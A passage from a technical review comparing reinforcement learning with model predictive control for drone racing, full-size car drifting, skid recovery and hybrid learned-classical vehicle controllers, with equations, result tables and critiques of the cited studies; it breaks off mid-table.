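In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced Swift on a real drone, using only an onboard camera and motion sensors. They trained the policy in simulation, flew it on the real track to measure the simulator's errors, corrected the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and recorded the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against 220 for expert pilots, although its camera had only a quarter of the frame rate of theirs. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with a gate, four followed a collision with the opponent, and two came from being slower. In the same study, planners that use model predictive control (MPC) matched or beat Swift when the drone's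 physics was simplified and its position was known perfectly, but they did far worse when those assumptions failed.

### Why RL beat MPC on the drone

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by comparing an RL policy with two MPC controllers on the same drone and track.

The tracking MPC follows a trajectory that a separate program has computed beforehand, over several hours, to be the fastest possible. At every cycle it minimises

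$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \Big[(x_k - \bar{x}_k)^\top Q\,(x_k - \bar{x}_k) + (u_k - \bar{u}_k)^\top R\,(u_k - \bar{u}_k)\Big],$$

where $x_k$ and $u_k$ are the predicted state and command at step $k$, $\bar{x}_k$ and $\bar{u}_k$ are the planned ones, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight the deviations. The trajectory works as a timetable, since it fixes where the drone should be at each moment. The contouring MPC has a path to follow but no timetable. It trades distance travelled along the path against distance from it, and so chooses its own speed.

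The RL policy has neither a path nor a timetable. Its reward at each step is

$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

with $g_k$ the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position, $\omega_k$ its rotation rate and $b = 0.01$. The first two terms add up to the distance by which the drone has come closer to the gate. A collision costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10.

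The two MPCs planned with the same simple model of the drone that the RL policy was trained on. Song and colleagues tested all three controllers in a simulator that used this model, in a second simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on the real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

| Controller | Simple simulator | Realistic simulator | Real drone |
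|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking MPC | 4.92 s, 44% | no success | no success |
| Contouring MPC | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| RL policy | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, the MPCs flew faster laps than the RL policy but often crashed, since even this test included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag. With realistic aerodynamics, the RL policy was faster and more reliable.

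To test whether RL's advantage comes from better optimisation, Song and colleagues trained an RL policy to minimise the tracking MPC's own cost function. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than the MPC did, and both failed in the realistic simulator.

Song and colleagues next kept the RL algorithm the same and changed the objective. They trained one policy on the tracking cost and another on gate progress, both without domain randomisation. Both policies flew well in the simple simulator. In the realistic one, the tracking policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate. They conclude that RL performed better because it optimised a better objective, not because it was a better optimiser.

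The tracking cost is a problem because it holds the drone to a schedule. The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has none left to catch up. If unexpected drag makes it 0.1 seconds late at 20 m/s, it is 2 m behind its planned position and can lower its tracking cost by cutting the next corner, even if the edge of a gate is in the way. The gate-progress objective has no schedule, so the drone heads for the next gate from wherever it is. Collisions are also penalized, so the policy learned to pass closer to the middle of the gates.

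The experiment doesn't test an MPC that optimises gate progress. Song and colleagues say that classical optimal control can't do this because the objective is nonconvex, meaning that a solver can get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. But the drone's MPCs already solve nonconvex problems, since its dynamics are nonlinear. The greater obstacles are probably that the target jumps when the drone passes a gate, and that the benefit of a good approach to one gate may come only after the MPC's short horizon has ended. RL can use the objective because it optimises beforehand, over whole flights. The better objective is therefore available partly because RL optimises differently, which makes the effects of the objective and the optimisation method harder to separate than the conclusion suggests.

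### Does the argument apply to cars?

It applies most directly to cars that follow a precomputed trajectory. Wurman and colleagues describe this as a common approach in autonomous racing, with an MPC carrying out the plan. A tyre at its friction limit has no spare force, like a drone at full thrust. If a plan enters a bend of 50 m radius at the highest speed that $\mu = 0.9$ allows, but the real friction is 10% lower, the tightest curve the car can follow at that speed has a radius of about 56 m, so the car runs wide and steering harder does not help.

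Many racing controllers for cars, however, do not follow a trajectory with preset times. Ilie and colleagues note that contouring MPC, which maximises progress along the centreline within the track edges, has worked for both racing cars and drones. They cite a Gran Turismo policy that was rewarded for progress along the centreline and penalised for hitting the wall, and they describe this as optimising the same objective directly. If a car's MPC already has nearly the right objective, there is less to gain from using RL to change it. The lap times on the scale car are consistent with this, as the policy barely beat a well-tuned MPC on average.

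A car's limits are also harder to know in advance than the drone's. Engineers can measure the drone's maximum thrust beforehand, although it falls as the battery drains. A car's limit depends on the road's grip, which can change within a single bend, and improving the objective does not give the controller a measure of that grip. Training on a range of surfaces prepares a policy for these changes, but it made the scale car slower on a surface with good grip.

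The drone policy also left the innermost loop to conventional control. It commanded total thrust and rotation rates, and a faster hand-designed controller turned these into motor commands. Song and colleagues chose this division partly because it made transfer from simulation easier. In their study, RL replaced only the planner and the MPC.

### Drifting full-size cars

Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, tested RL on two full-size cars at the Toyota Research Institute. The Toyota GR Supra had a stronger engine, drift steering and suspension, and faster actuators. The Lexus LC 500 had only the changes needed for a computer to drive it, which made it easier to spin by accident. The policy commanded steering angle and engine torque on both cars.

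They built a simulator for each car from very little data: 17 drifting attempts with the Supra and 21 with the Lexus, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The model has the form

$$d\begin{bmatrix} r \\ V \\ \beta \\ \omega_r \end{bmatrix} = f_\theta(x,u)\,dt + \Sigma_\theta(x,u)\,dW,$$

where $V$ is the speed, $\omega_r$ the speed of the rear wheels, $x$ the car's state and $u$ the command. The function $f_\theta$ contains the ordinary single-track equations, but small neural networks supply the tyre forces. The last term adds random disturbances, with $dW$ as the source of randomness and $\Sigma_\theta$, another small network, setting their size. This is a stochastic differential equation, so the same command in the same state can lead to slightly different motions.

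The training program fits the model to stretches of 0.5 to 2 seconds of recorded driving, much as for the scale car. It penalises both errors that are large relative to the disturbances the model predicts and large predicted disturbances. The predicted disturbances are therefore large only where the recorded motion is hard to predict. The data thus determine how much to randomise the simulator, which Czechmanowski and colleagues had to choose by hand.

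The reward borrows from professional drifting competitions, where judges look for a large angle, momentum, smoothness and accuracy at a few marked points. Rewarding sideslip directly would cause trouble whenever the car swings from a left drift to a right one, because $\beta$ has to pass through zero. Djeumou and colleagues instead reward the energy that the rear tyres absorb by sliding. In each time step $\Delta t$ this is

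$$R_{tire} = \Delta t\,\big(|u_y F_{yr}| + |u_x F_{xr}|\big),$$

in which $u_y$ is the sideways sliding speed at the rear axle, and $u_x$ is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the car's forward speed. Force times speed is power. For example, a rear axle that slides sideways at 5 m/s against a force of 6,000 N absorbs 30 kW, mostly as heat and worn rubber. The policy can collect this reward by sliding at a large angle, spinning the wheels or both. Five further terms reward progress and closeness to the marked points, called waypoints, and penalise jerky motion, abrupt commands and nearness to the track edge. PPO then trained the policy in 2,048 simulated cars at once.

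The test layouts were a circle (the "donut"), half a figure of eight and a slalom, on a track up to 14 m wide. The Supra's rear bumper had to pass over one to three waypoints, some only half a metre from the edge.

| Full-size car and layout | Average distance from waypoints (cm) |
|---|---|
| Supra, donut | 17.2 ± 8 |
| Supra, half figure of eight | 39.2 ± 16 |
| Supra, slalom | 37.8 ± 27 |
| Lexus, donut | 9.6 ± 3 |
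| Lexus, figure of eight | 24.3 ± 11 |

The best figure, about 10 cm, comes from the simplest layout, which had a single waypoint. These distances measure accuracy only at the waypoints, and the path between them varied from run to run. The Supra reached up to 63° of sideslip and the Lexus 45°. All the Supra's runs stayed within the track, which was much wider than a traffic lane. A car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide takes up nearly 5 m of the road's width when it slides at 55°.

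Most of these policies were trained for one layout and one set of waypoints. Djeumou and colleagues also trained a policy on random waypoints and tested it in the Supra on an arrangement they had not specifically trained it for. Over three runs, the car came within an average of 27 cm of the first waypoint and 18 cm of the second.

The policies worked better with new waypoints than with new tyres. A policy trained on data from one of the two types of tyre used on the Lexus often spun or left the track on the other. A policy trained on data from both types stayed on the track with either, but missed the waypoints by more on the type with less data. The random disturbances in the model evidently did not cover a change to a tyre that was missing from the training data.

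In *Sim-to-Real Application of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous, Real Vehicle Drifting*, Tóth, Viharos and colleagues (2024) set a more limited task for a production sports car at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. A separate controller brought the car to 28 km/h, and a policy trained with SAC then took over the steering and accelerator. Its target was one drift equilibrium, with a forward speed of 10 m/s, a yaw rate of 0.83 rad/s and a sideslip angle of about 19°. At that equilibrium, the car travels at 38 km/h around a circle of about 13 m radius. The reward depended on how close the car's velocities were to the target and how smoothly the policy used the controls. The policy had to work for friction coefficients from 0.6 to 0.95, which covers damp and dry asphalt but not snow.

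The policy ran on the real car without further training there, but the researchers used the car to improve the simulator. They tested each version on the car, adjusted the domain randomisation based on the results, and repeated this until the car could drift. They present the work as a proof of concept. RL was not the first method to control this car while drifting, as earlier research had used a linear-quadratic controller and MPC.

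Both projects drove a full-size car past the peak of its tyre curve and kept it there, which is good evidence that RL can handle real tyres. However, the Hungarian car was at its handling limit while travelling at only 38 km/h, and neither policy could use the brakes. In a motorway emergency, a controller would have to combine braking and steering at three times that speed, in a lane narrower than the space a drifting car takes up.

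### Full-size racing cars

The fastest full-size driverless cars compete in races such as those of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, which ran at Imola in 2026. Maher (2026), in *AI racing explained as 'robot' cars close in on F1 driver pace*, reports that these cars could once barely get round a circuit and are now a few seconds slower than human drivers. That is rapid progress, but the remaining gap is large for racing. Sophy beat its human opponent by 0.2 seconds on one track in a game, and the policy driving the scale car beat the expert driver by a similarly small margin.

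These lap times can't show whether RL or MPC is better. A slow lap can result from poor position estimates, a cautious planner or cold tyres as well as from a weak controller, and a good lap time doesn't indicate how the team built its controller. MPC is a reasonable guess for many of the cars, given its popularity in the survey by Betz and colleagues, but it is unclear whether any of the teams trained its controller by RL.

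### How fair were the comparisons?

In the drone study, the tracking MPC crashed the real drone at launch because it had no thrust in reserve. In their own flights, its developers had planned with less thrust than the drone could deliver, and they completed every flight at 6.12 seconds a lap. The contouring MPC's developers had also accepted a slower lap, 5.8 seconds, for reliability. The RL policy's 5.35 seconds is 8 to 13% faster than these versions, but it succeeded in only 85% of its runs. Some of the gap therefore reflects how much risk each team accepted. The RL policy also trained with domain randomisation, while neither MPC had equivalent protection against model errors, such as that provided by the tube MPC described earlier.

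Song and colleagues stress that an expert had to tune the contouring MPC at the track, while the RL policy flew without further adjustment. But RL required them to identify the drone's physical properties, measure its delay and decide what to randomise. Kaufmann and colleagues had to collect data on the race track, and Tóth and colleagues alternated between simulator and car. Toyota's drifting reward has six terms, with weights that range from 0.001 for the track edge to 5,000 for the waypoints. People have to choose these weights, as they do the weights in an MPC's cost function.

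For the full-size cars, the only comparison with model-based control uses published figures. Djeumou and colleagues report that the Supra reached 55° of sideslip on the donut, 15° more than a model-based controller had reached on the same track while following a reference trajectory. But their policy earned reward for sliding, whereas a controller that follows a reference aims for the sideslip in its plan. The larger angle therefore shows that the policy pushed the car further, but not that it was more accurate or less likely to spin. The policy's clear advantage is that it needs no reference trajectory, whereas most drifting MPCs need one computed in advance.

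Both RL and MPC can use a learned tyre model. Djeumou and colleagues took the basic form of theirs from earlier work in which an MPC used it to drift a car. An MPC with a crude tyre formula is therefore a weak baseline for a policy trained on a good tyre model. The MPC that Ilie and colleagues built had this disadvantage. In the scale-car study, where the MPC did not have it, RL's lead in average lap time almost disappeared.

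In a comparable test on a full-size car, the MPC and the policy would have the same tyre model, driving data and hours on the track for tuning. The test would record spins and departures from the track as well as lap times. The runs would also have to be repeated on other tyres and surfaces, because a change of tyres alone made one of the Lexus policies spin.

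## Can a learned controller rescue a car in an unforeseen emergency?

A drifting policy reaches the handling limit on purpose, on a track its designers chose, whereas a driver who meets black ice reaches it by accident, and the car may already be rotating. Djeumou and colleagues presented drifting as a skill that could help future driverless cars keep control in bad conditions and avoid collisions, but their experiments tested only the drifting. Other researchers have tested learned controllers in simulated and staged emergencies.

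### Preventing a skid and recovering from one

Electronic stability control (ESC) prevents many skids by braking individual wheels. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) argue that ESC can't recover a car that is already skidding, because ESC doesn't steer. Few ordinary drivers can counter-steer and work the pedals well enough to recover the car themselves. Lee and Kong say oversteer caused more than 18,852 fatal accidents in the United States from 2011 to 2020.

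A simulator can start thousands of cars in a slide on ice, so a policy can practise this rare emergency far more than any human driver does. Other emergencies never come up in training, because nobody thought of them or because the simulator can't represent them. The single-track model, for instance, lumps the left and right tyres together, so it can't represent a burst front-left tyre or a road with ice on only one side. Most published successes involve emergencies that the designers simulated.

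### What counts as a recovery

Earlier researchers each chose their own criterion. One group used RL to steady a simulated car after a rear-end collision and counted a run as a success once the car had stopped. Ilie and colleagues instead start from the phase plane, where driving straight ahead is the stable equilibrium, and draw a box around it. A car has recovered when seven conditions hold at the same moment:

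$$|\delta| \le 10^\circ, \quad |\beta| \le 4^\circ, \quad |r| \le 10^\circ/\text{s}, \quad |\dot{\beta}| \le 7\ \text{rad/s}, \quad |\dot{r}| \le 17.5\ \text{rad/s}^2, \quad |e_\psi| \le 5^\circ, \quad |e_y| \le 1.1\ \text{m}$$

The first five describe the car's motion and steering, and the last two describe its alignment with the lane. The car must also stay within 1.1 m of the centreline the whole time.

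The limits on $\dot{\beta}$ and $\dot{r}$ are meant to exclude a car that is only swinging through the straight-ahead position on its way into another skid. They are too loose to do this well, since they let $\beta$ and $r$ go from zero to their own limits in a single 0.01-second step. Lee and Kong's criterion is stricter here, requiring the sideslip angle to stay below 1° for 100 steps, or five seconds.

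The lane is also wide for a 1:10-scale car. Its 2.2 m width equals 22 m at full size, or about six ordinary lanes. A recovery that used the full width would take a real car off most roads.

### Racing first, recovery second

Ilie and colleagues expected a policy that had learned to race by drifting to already have much of the skill needed for recovery. They trained their racing policy on a straight lane for another 50 million steps, or nearly six days of simulated driving. Each run started at a random speed between 2 and 12 m/s, with up to 20° of sideslip, a yaw rate of up to 45°/s and a heading error of up to 45°, in either direction. The policy earned 100 points for recovering, lost 50 for leaving the lane and lost 0.01 at every step.

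The deduction is meant to encourage quick recoveries, but an extra second subtracts only one point. Discounting probably matters more, because with a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the software they used, an extra second shrinks the 100-point reward to 37.

They kept the racing policy's actor but replaced the critic, which had learned to predict racing rewards. They also increased the random noise in the commands so that the policy would try new manoeuvres instead of just racing.

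The test's 294 starting states combined seven sideslip angles, seven yaw rates, two speeds and three heading errors. The sideslip angles reached 80° and the yaw rates 745°/s, or about two full turns a second. Only six of the states were within the range used in recovery training, although all the speeds and heading errors fell within it.

| Controller (simulated scale car) | Recoveries out of 294 | Average time where Stanley also recovered (s) |
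|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 | 0.789 |
| MPC | 43 | 0.774 |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 0.352 |
| Recovery training only, wider range of starts | 87 | 0.335 |
| Recovery training only, range widened in stages | 92 | 0.873 |
| Racing training only | 95 | 0.969 |
| Racing, then recovery training | 109 | 0.347 |

The racing policy had no recovery training, yet it did as well as the policy trained only on recovery, though the two succeeded from different states. Stanley recovered almost only when the car was already rotating out of its skid. The racing policy also recovered when the rotation was making the skid worse, where the recovery-only policy had trouble. Ilie and colleagues explain that a racing car gets into such states in corners, and that the policy was applying the manoeuvre it used to end a drift.

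Widening the range of starting states did not help, possibly because many of the added states were hopeless and the policy learned little from them. Ilie and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from racing rather than from broader experience in general. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the comparison with Stanley. They report only one count per policy, and RL training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce noticeably different policies, so a gap of 15 states could partly be luck.

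They also describe the 294 test states as more extreme than any in training. That is true of the states in which training runs started, but the car also reached large sideslip angles and yaw rates when it drifted through corners or spun off the track, so states similar to some of the 294 had probably occurred during racing.

### Why the recovery rate depends on the grid

The best policy recovered from 37% of the states, but that doesn't mean it would save 37% of skidding cars. Ilie and colleagues widened the grid until no controller could recover from its corners, and they call the resulting rates "not intrinsically meaningful". Adding another 294 unrecoverable states would have cut the same policy's rate to 18.5%. Two of the states start with no sideslip, rotation or heading error, so they already meet the definition of recovery.

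They therefore prefer to report the improvement over Stanley:

$$\frac{109 - 38}{38} = 186.8\%$$

Adding states from which neither controller can recover wouldn't change this figure, but adding states from which both recover would lower it. With 100 more states of the second kind, the improvement would be 71 out of 138, or 51%. To be relevant to road safety, the figure would have to weight each state by how often real cars get into it.

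### Recovery on a 1:10-scale car

Ilie and colleagues then retrained both stages in a simulator fitted to a real scale-model car. They put 3D-printed plastic covers on the car's tyres and ran it on a smooth epoxy floor so that it would skid at low speed. In each run, the car replayed recorded commands that threw it into a skid, and then the controller took over. The skids varied from run to run, so the table gives medians.

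| Starting state (real scale car) | Sideslip | Yaw rate | Speed | RL policy | Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −6° | 45°/s | 3.9 m/s | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Medium | −19° | 92°/s | 3.5 m/s | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 28° | −120°/s | 3.2 m/s | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers discarded one corrupted run, leaving 179. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, although even 30 successes in 30 runs don't rule out occasional failures. In the hard state, the car also started out pointing 36° away from the lane.

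The real-car tests stayed much closer to the training range than the simulated ones. The easy state was at the edge of that range, and even the hard state had only a third of the largest sideslip and a sixth of the largest yaw rate in the simulated grid. The policy still failed half the time in the hard state. All three states were tested on one floor with one set of tyre covers, the same ones used to fit the simulator.

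Ilie and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their baselines are conservative, and they don't claim to beat the best MPC built for drifting. Stanley was the only baseline they tested on the real car. The policy received the car's state from an outside source in simulation and in the real-car tests, which used motion-capture cameras that a road car lacks. The reference path was always straight. They also note that no formal guarantee is available for a learned controller, so they compare the controllers by experiment.

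### Skidding towards an obstacle

A car that regains its grip can still hit an obstacle. Lee and Kong trained a policy to recover from a skid and avoid obstacles at the same time, using a simulated full-size BMW saloon. They copied a driver-training exercise in which a moving plate in the road knocks the rear of the car sideways. In their version, a twisting force acts on the car for 0.3 seconds, enough to set it rotating at about 50°/s if the tyres offered no resistance. One or two obstacles stand 30 to 70 m ahead on a three-lane road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. At 70 km/h the car would need about 48 m to stop even if travelling straight, so braking alone can't prevent a collision with the nearer obstacles.

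The policy receives eight measurements of the car's motion and 90 distances to the nearest obstacle or road edge, one for each degree of a forward-facing arc. It controls the pedals and how fast the steering wheel turns, up to 700°/s. An earlier version controlled the steering angle and learned to swing the wheel from one end to the other within one time step, at 18,000°/s.

Random exploration rarely solves this task, because one wrong command can make the car spin. Lee and Kong therefore added 21 minutes of recordings from a human driver, who was not good at it either: he or she succeeded in about 15% of the tests. If a policy simply copies such recordings, it also copies the mistakes. Their algorithm, a variant of SAC, gives each recorded command $a_d$ a weight of

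$$w = \max\big(\bar{Q}(s,a_d) - Q(s,a),\; 0\big),$$

where $a$ is the policy's own command in the same state. The policy imitates the driver only where the critic expects the driver's command to turn out better. Training also adds the policy's own above-average runs to the recordings, so the examples improve over time.

In 500 simulated tests, the policy stabilised the car and avoided the obstacles 409 times (82%), compared with 95 for ordinary SAC and 2 for plain imitation. It succeeded 391 times when a real steering unit carried out the commands and the rest of the car was still simulated. Lee and Kong judge that 87 of the 91 failures in the fully simulated tests were unavoidable because obstacles completely blocked the direction in which the car was sliding, so they claim a 99% success rate. That figure depends on whether escape was physically impossible in those 87 cases, which an optimisation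 program could check by searching for an escape path in each.

For comparison, two hand-designed controllers, a linear-quadratic regulator and an MPC, had to follow 100 paths that the policy had driven successfully. The regulator completed 71 and the MPC 47. This choice of paths made the test hard for them. Neither controller could use the pedals, both relied on a linear model of the car, and the MPC planned only 0.3 seconds ahead.

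The most informative result for an unforeseen emergency comes from changing the simulated car and road without retraining the policy. The success rate was 74% with 20% more mass and 69% with 20% more resistance to rotation, but it fell to 37% with 20% less friction. Lee and Kong attribute this drop to the tyres, which couldn't supply enough force on the slipperier road to recover, even at full counter-steer. If so, no controller would have done much better. But the policy had trained at a single friction value, so part of the drop may come from commands that were wrong for the new surface. Retraining at the lower friction would show how large that part is.

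### Avoiding a collision before control is lost

Nobody has yet shown these recoveries on a full-size car. In the tests on real vehicles, the car is still under control when it has to swerve. In *From Simulation to Reality*, Suplin and Yechiel (2025) trained a policy in simulation to handle the steering in collision avoidance, then ran it on a real vehicle without further training. It carried out aggressive manoeuvres, and they describe its results as competitive with state-of-the-art controllers while requiring less computation, so its main advantage is efficiency rather than better avoidance. Jiang and colleagues tested an obstacle-avoidance policy on a production car at about 15 m/s on a slippery road with ESC switched off.

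Hand-designed controllers can make such swerves too. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) describes an emergency lane change in which an MPC steered a real vehicle around an obstacle near its handling limit, while slowing it towards 20 m/s so that a human could take over. In simulation, the program in *Reference-Free, Long-Horizon Trajectory Optimization for Aggressive Autonomous Driving in Milliseconds* (Sharma, Goh and Djeumou, 2026) planned a path around obstacles at 90 km/h in 72 milliseconds, without a trajectory prepared in advance. The path involved drifting, and the program found no solution when drifting was ruled out. Computing time has been one of the main arguments for RL in emergencies, and this result weakens it. A planner this fast would also be a much stronger baseline than Stanley.

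### Does skill at the limit carry over?

The best argument that a learned controller can rescue a car in an unforeseen emergency comes from physics. Whatever caused a skid, the same few quantities describe the car's motion afterwards: speed, sideslip, yaw rate, heading and position. A policy that can recover from a wide range of combinations of these doesn't need to have encountered the particular puddle or collision that produced them. The racing policy's 95 recoveries support this, since its designers had not trained it to recover.

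In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of task. They trained two policies in simulation, one only to overtake race cars and the other to race against oncoming traffic, then put them on a 1:10-scale car at a model intersection with another car approaching. In head-on encounters, the overtaking policy avoided a collision in 3 of 10 trials, the oncoming-traffic policy in 6, and an MPC in 1. Both policies avoided a collision in 8 of 10 trials when the other car came from the right and in 7 of 10 when it came from the left. The MPC avoided one fewer on each side.

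The MPC's head-on failures were probably due more to its simplified model and short horizon than to its computing time of 13 milliseconds, which the researchers blame. The car was driving at 1 m/s, so it moved only about 1.3 cm in that time. That speed is also far below the car's handling limit, so the trials provide little evidence about skill with sliding tyres. The policy that had practised with oncoming cars did twice as well in head-on encounters, which suggests that skill carries over better when training resembles the emergency.

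The argument from physics is incomplete because an emergency can change how the car responds as well as how it is moving. On ice, the same counter-steer produces less force, and after a tyre bursts, the car pulls to one side. Kim and Sreenath (2026) say in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that RL policies often fail when the physics differs from training, and that domain randomisation doesn't fully solve this. Lee and Kong's result with less friction is consistent with such failures, as are the spins when Djeumou and colleagues changed the tyres on the Lexus.

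Designers can deal with such changes if they anticipate them. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), driving policies handled sudden patches of ice in a detailed simulator without further training, although they received only the car's current state and no information about the surface. The researchers credit the variety of training conditions, and found that policies trained without enough unusual conditions were not robust.

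Training on varied conditions also has limits. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on simulated robots whose physical properties, such as friction and mass, were scaled beyond the training range. The policies mostly held up when one property was out of range, but did much worse when two were. Real emergencies can easily combine changes, such as a heavily loaded car with worn tyres on a wet road. Testing each change separately, as Lee and Kong did, may therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

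A neural network also returns a command for any input, however unfamiliar. The command may still be a good one, but it doesn't show whether training covered the situation. The network that Ilie and colleagues used contains functions that level off for large inputs, so in an extreme skid its output probably settles near a constant, such as full counter-steer. That is roughly right in many skids, which might explain some of the recoveries far outside the training range. On a different surface or with a damaged car, the same command could start a skid in the opposite direction.

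For this reason Sharma and colleagues object that RL's reliability in unfamiliar scenarios is hard to guarantee. One of them, Djeumou, had led the drifting experiments at Toyota. An optimiser avoids part of the problem, because it plans afresh from the car's actual state and needs no experience of that state. Their planner still depends on a correct value for friction, but it also predicts where the car will be a tenth of a second later. If the car is somewhere else, the software can detect that the model no longer fits. A policy outputs only a command, so engineers would have to run a separate vehicle model beside it to get the same warning.

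## Should learning replace the hand-designed controller or assist it?

If a network sends its commands straight to the steering and pedals, nothing else in the car corrects a bad command. Many researchers therefore keep a hand-designed controller and give the network only part of the work. The table shows the main ways to do this. In it, $x$ is the car's state, $\pi$ is the network and $u$ is the command that reaches the actuators.

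| Arrangement | Signal path | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | $u = \pi(x)$ | A wrong output goes straight to the wheels |
| Learned correction (residual learning) | $u = u_{classical} + u_{learned}$ | The correction works against the classical command |
| Blending | $u = (1-w)\,u_{MPC} + w\,u_{learned}$ | The network outweighs the MPC, or the average of two good commands is a bad one |
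| Learned tuning | $\theta = \pi(x)$, then $u = u_{classical}(x;\theta)$ | The gains or cost weights $\theta$ don't suit the situation |
| Learned planning | path $= \pi(x)$, then $u = u_{tracker}(x, \text{path})$ | The path demands more grip than the road offers |

Engineers can also add a safety filter, which overrides unsafe commands, to any of these.

### Adding a correction to a classical command

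Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *RLPP*, tested a learned correction on a real 1:10-scale car that used only its onboard sensors and computer. Their classical controller was pure pursuit, which picks a point on the path a fixed distance ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads to it:

$$\delta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{2\,l\,p}{d^2}\right)$$

Here $l$ is the distance between the axles, $d$ the distance to the point and $p$ the point's sideways offset. The formula assumes that the tyres don't slip, so it is least accurate in fast bends. The speed command was 80% of the speed set by a precomputed racing line.

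The network added a correction to both steering and speed. It trained with SAC for just under four hours in a simulator, while pure pursuit drove the simulated car. The simulator was inaccurate, so the researchers scaled the correction to 55% on the real car, the highest setting at which it could finish ten laps in a row. Adjusting this one number was much easier than retraining the network.

The network's correction cut the average lap time from 14.35 to 13.60 seconds, or about 5%. A policy that controlled the car directly couldn't complete ten laps, even after the researchers scaled down its speed. But an MPC and a version of pure pursuit with a table of tyre behaviour were both about 7% faster than the corrected controller. The correction gave only part of the benefit of a tyre model, but the researchers didn't have to fit one to the car.

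### Why a bounded correction does not ensure stability

Suppose that the learned correction can never exceed some limit. A simplified model with a single error $e$, such as the distance from the path, shows what this limit achieves:

$$\dot{e} = -c\,e + w, \qquad |w| \le b$$

The classical controller reduces the error at a rate $c\,e$, and $w$ is the effect of the correction. Without the correction, the error decays. Suppose the network has learned a correction that pushes the wrong way, with $w = \kappa e$ for small errors. The equation becomes $\dot{e} = (\kappa - c)\,e$, so even a tiny error grows if $\kappa > c$.

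The error stops growing when the correction reaches its limit, at $e = b/c$. With $c = 1$ per second and $b = 0.2$ m/s, the car ends up 20 cm from the path. The limit bounds the error, but the car no longer returns to the path, so the controller is not stable in the usual sense. Stability near the path depends on how sharply the correction changes with the error, and limiting the correction's size doesn't limit that.

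The model also assumes that the classical controller corrects more strongly as the error grows. This assumption fails near the handling limit, where a correction that is harmless in ordinary driving can push the tyres past their peak grip. How large a correction is harmless also depends on the road. A 2° steering correction is modest for a tyre that starts to slide at a slip angle of 6°, but on snow, with a third of the friction, the same tyre starts to slide at about 2°.

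### Blending a policy with MPC

Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, took a weighted average of the steering commands from a SAC policy and an MPC. The tests used a linear simulation of a full-size car at 15 m/s, in which the tyres never reach their grip limit. Tatari tried several weights and chose 12 parts policy to 1 part MPC, mainly because the policy tracked the path better in the standard test. The root-mean-square distance from the path was 2.83 cm for the MPC, 1.67 cm for the policy and 1.71 cm for the blend.

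Tatari then ran each controller from 25 starting states, using five separately trained policies. The MPC and a PID controller kept the car within a metre of the path in all 125 runs. The policy and the blend failed in the same three runs, all from corners of the policy's training range, where the car started 40 cm from the path and pointed almost 6° away from it.

The MPC has too little weight in the blend to cancel a large steering error by the policy. The steering limit is 0.4 radians, so the MPC contributes at most $0.4/13 \approx 0.031$ radians, or less than 2°, while a policy steering fully the wrong way contributes 0.369 radians. The blended command always stays within the steering limit, but that doesn't keep the car on the path.

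With equal weights, the MPC could cancel any command from the policy. In the standard test, an equal blend kept nearly three-quarters of the improvement over the MPC, with a typical error of 2.02 cm. Tatari didn't repeat the 125 runs with this blend, so it is unclear whether the blend would have prevented the three failures. Tatari proposes shifting weight towards the MPC when the car's sensors or messages from other vehicles indicate unfamiliar conditions.

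Averaging can also fail in a way that these tests couldn't reveal. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, the policy may steer left around it while the MPC steers right. Either command would avoid the obstacle, but their average steers the vehicle straight into it.

### Letting a network choose the MPC's weights

A network can instead tune the MPC while the car drives. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) tested this on a simulated full-size Volkswagen van in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*. An automatic search first found 26 sets of cost weights, some better on straights and others in bends, and rejected any set that broke the MPC's limits or let the van stray too far. A policy trained with PPO then picked one of the sets every 1.6 seconds. Even before training, when the policy chose arbitrarily, the van drove about as well as with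 fixed weights tuned by an expert. After training, the policy balanced path and speed errors better than any single set did.

The researchers call this safe learning because every set of weights had passed the search's tests. But those tests kept the weights fixed, and switching between individually stable controllers can make the whole system unstable. Waiting 1.6 seconds between switches makes instability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

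In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) gave the network more freedom, letting it set each of seven MPC weights anywhere within a fixed range every 0.02 seconds. They tested it in detailed simulations of two full-size race cars that reach over 80 m/s. They deliberately made the simulated tyres and aerodynamics differ from the MPC's model. The table gives results from 120 seconds on the Monza circuit.

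| Choice of weights (simulated full-size car) | Average distance from path (m) | Largest distance (m) | Highest jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned by an expert | 0.167 | 1.50 | 16 |
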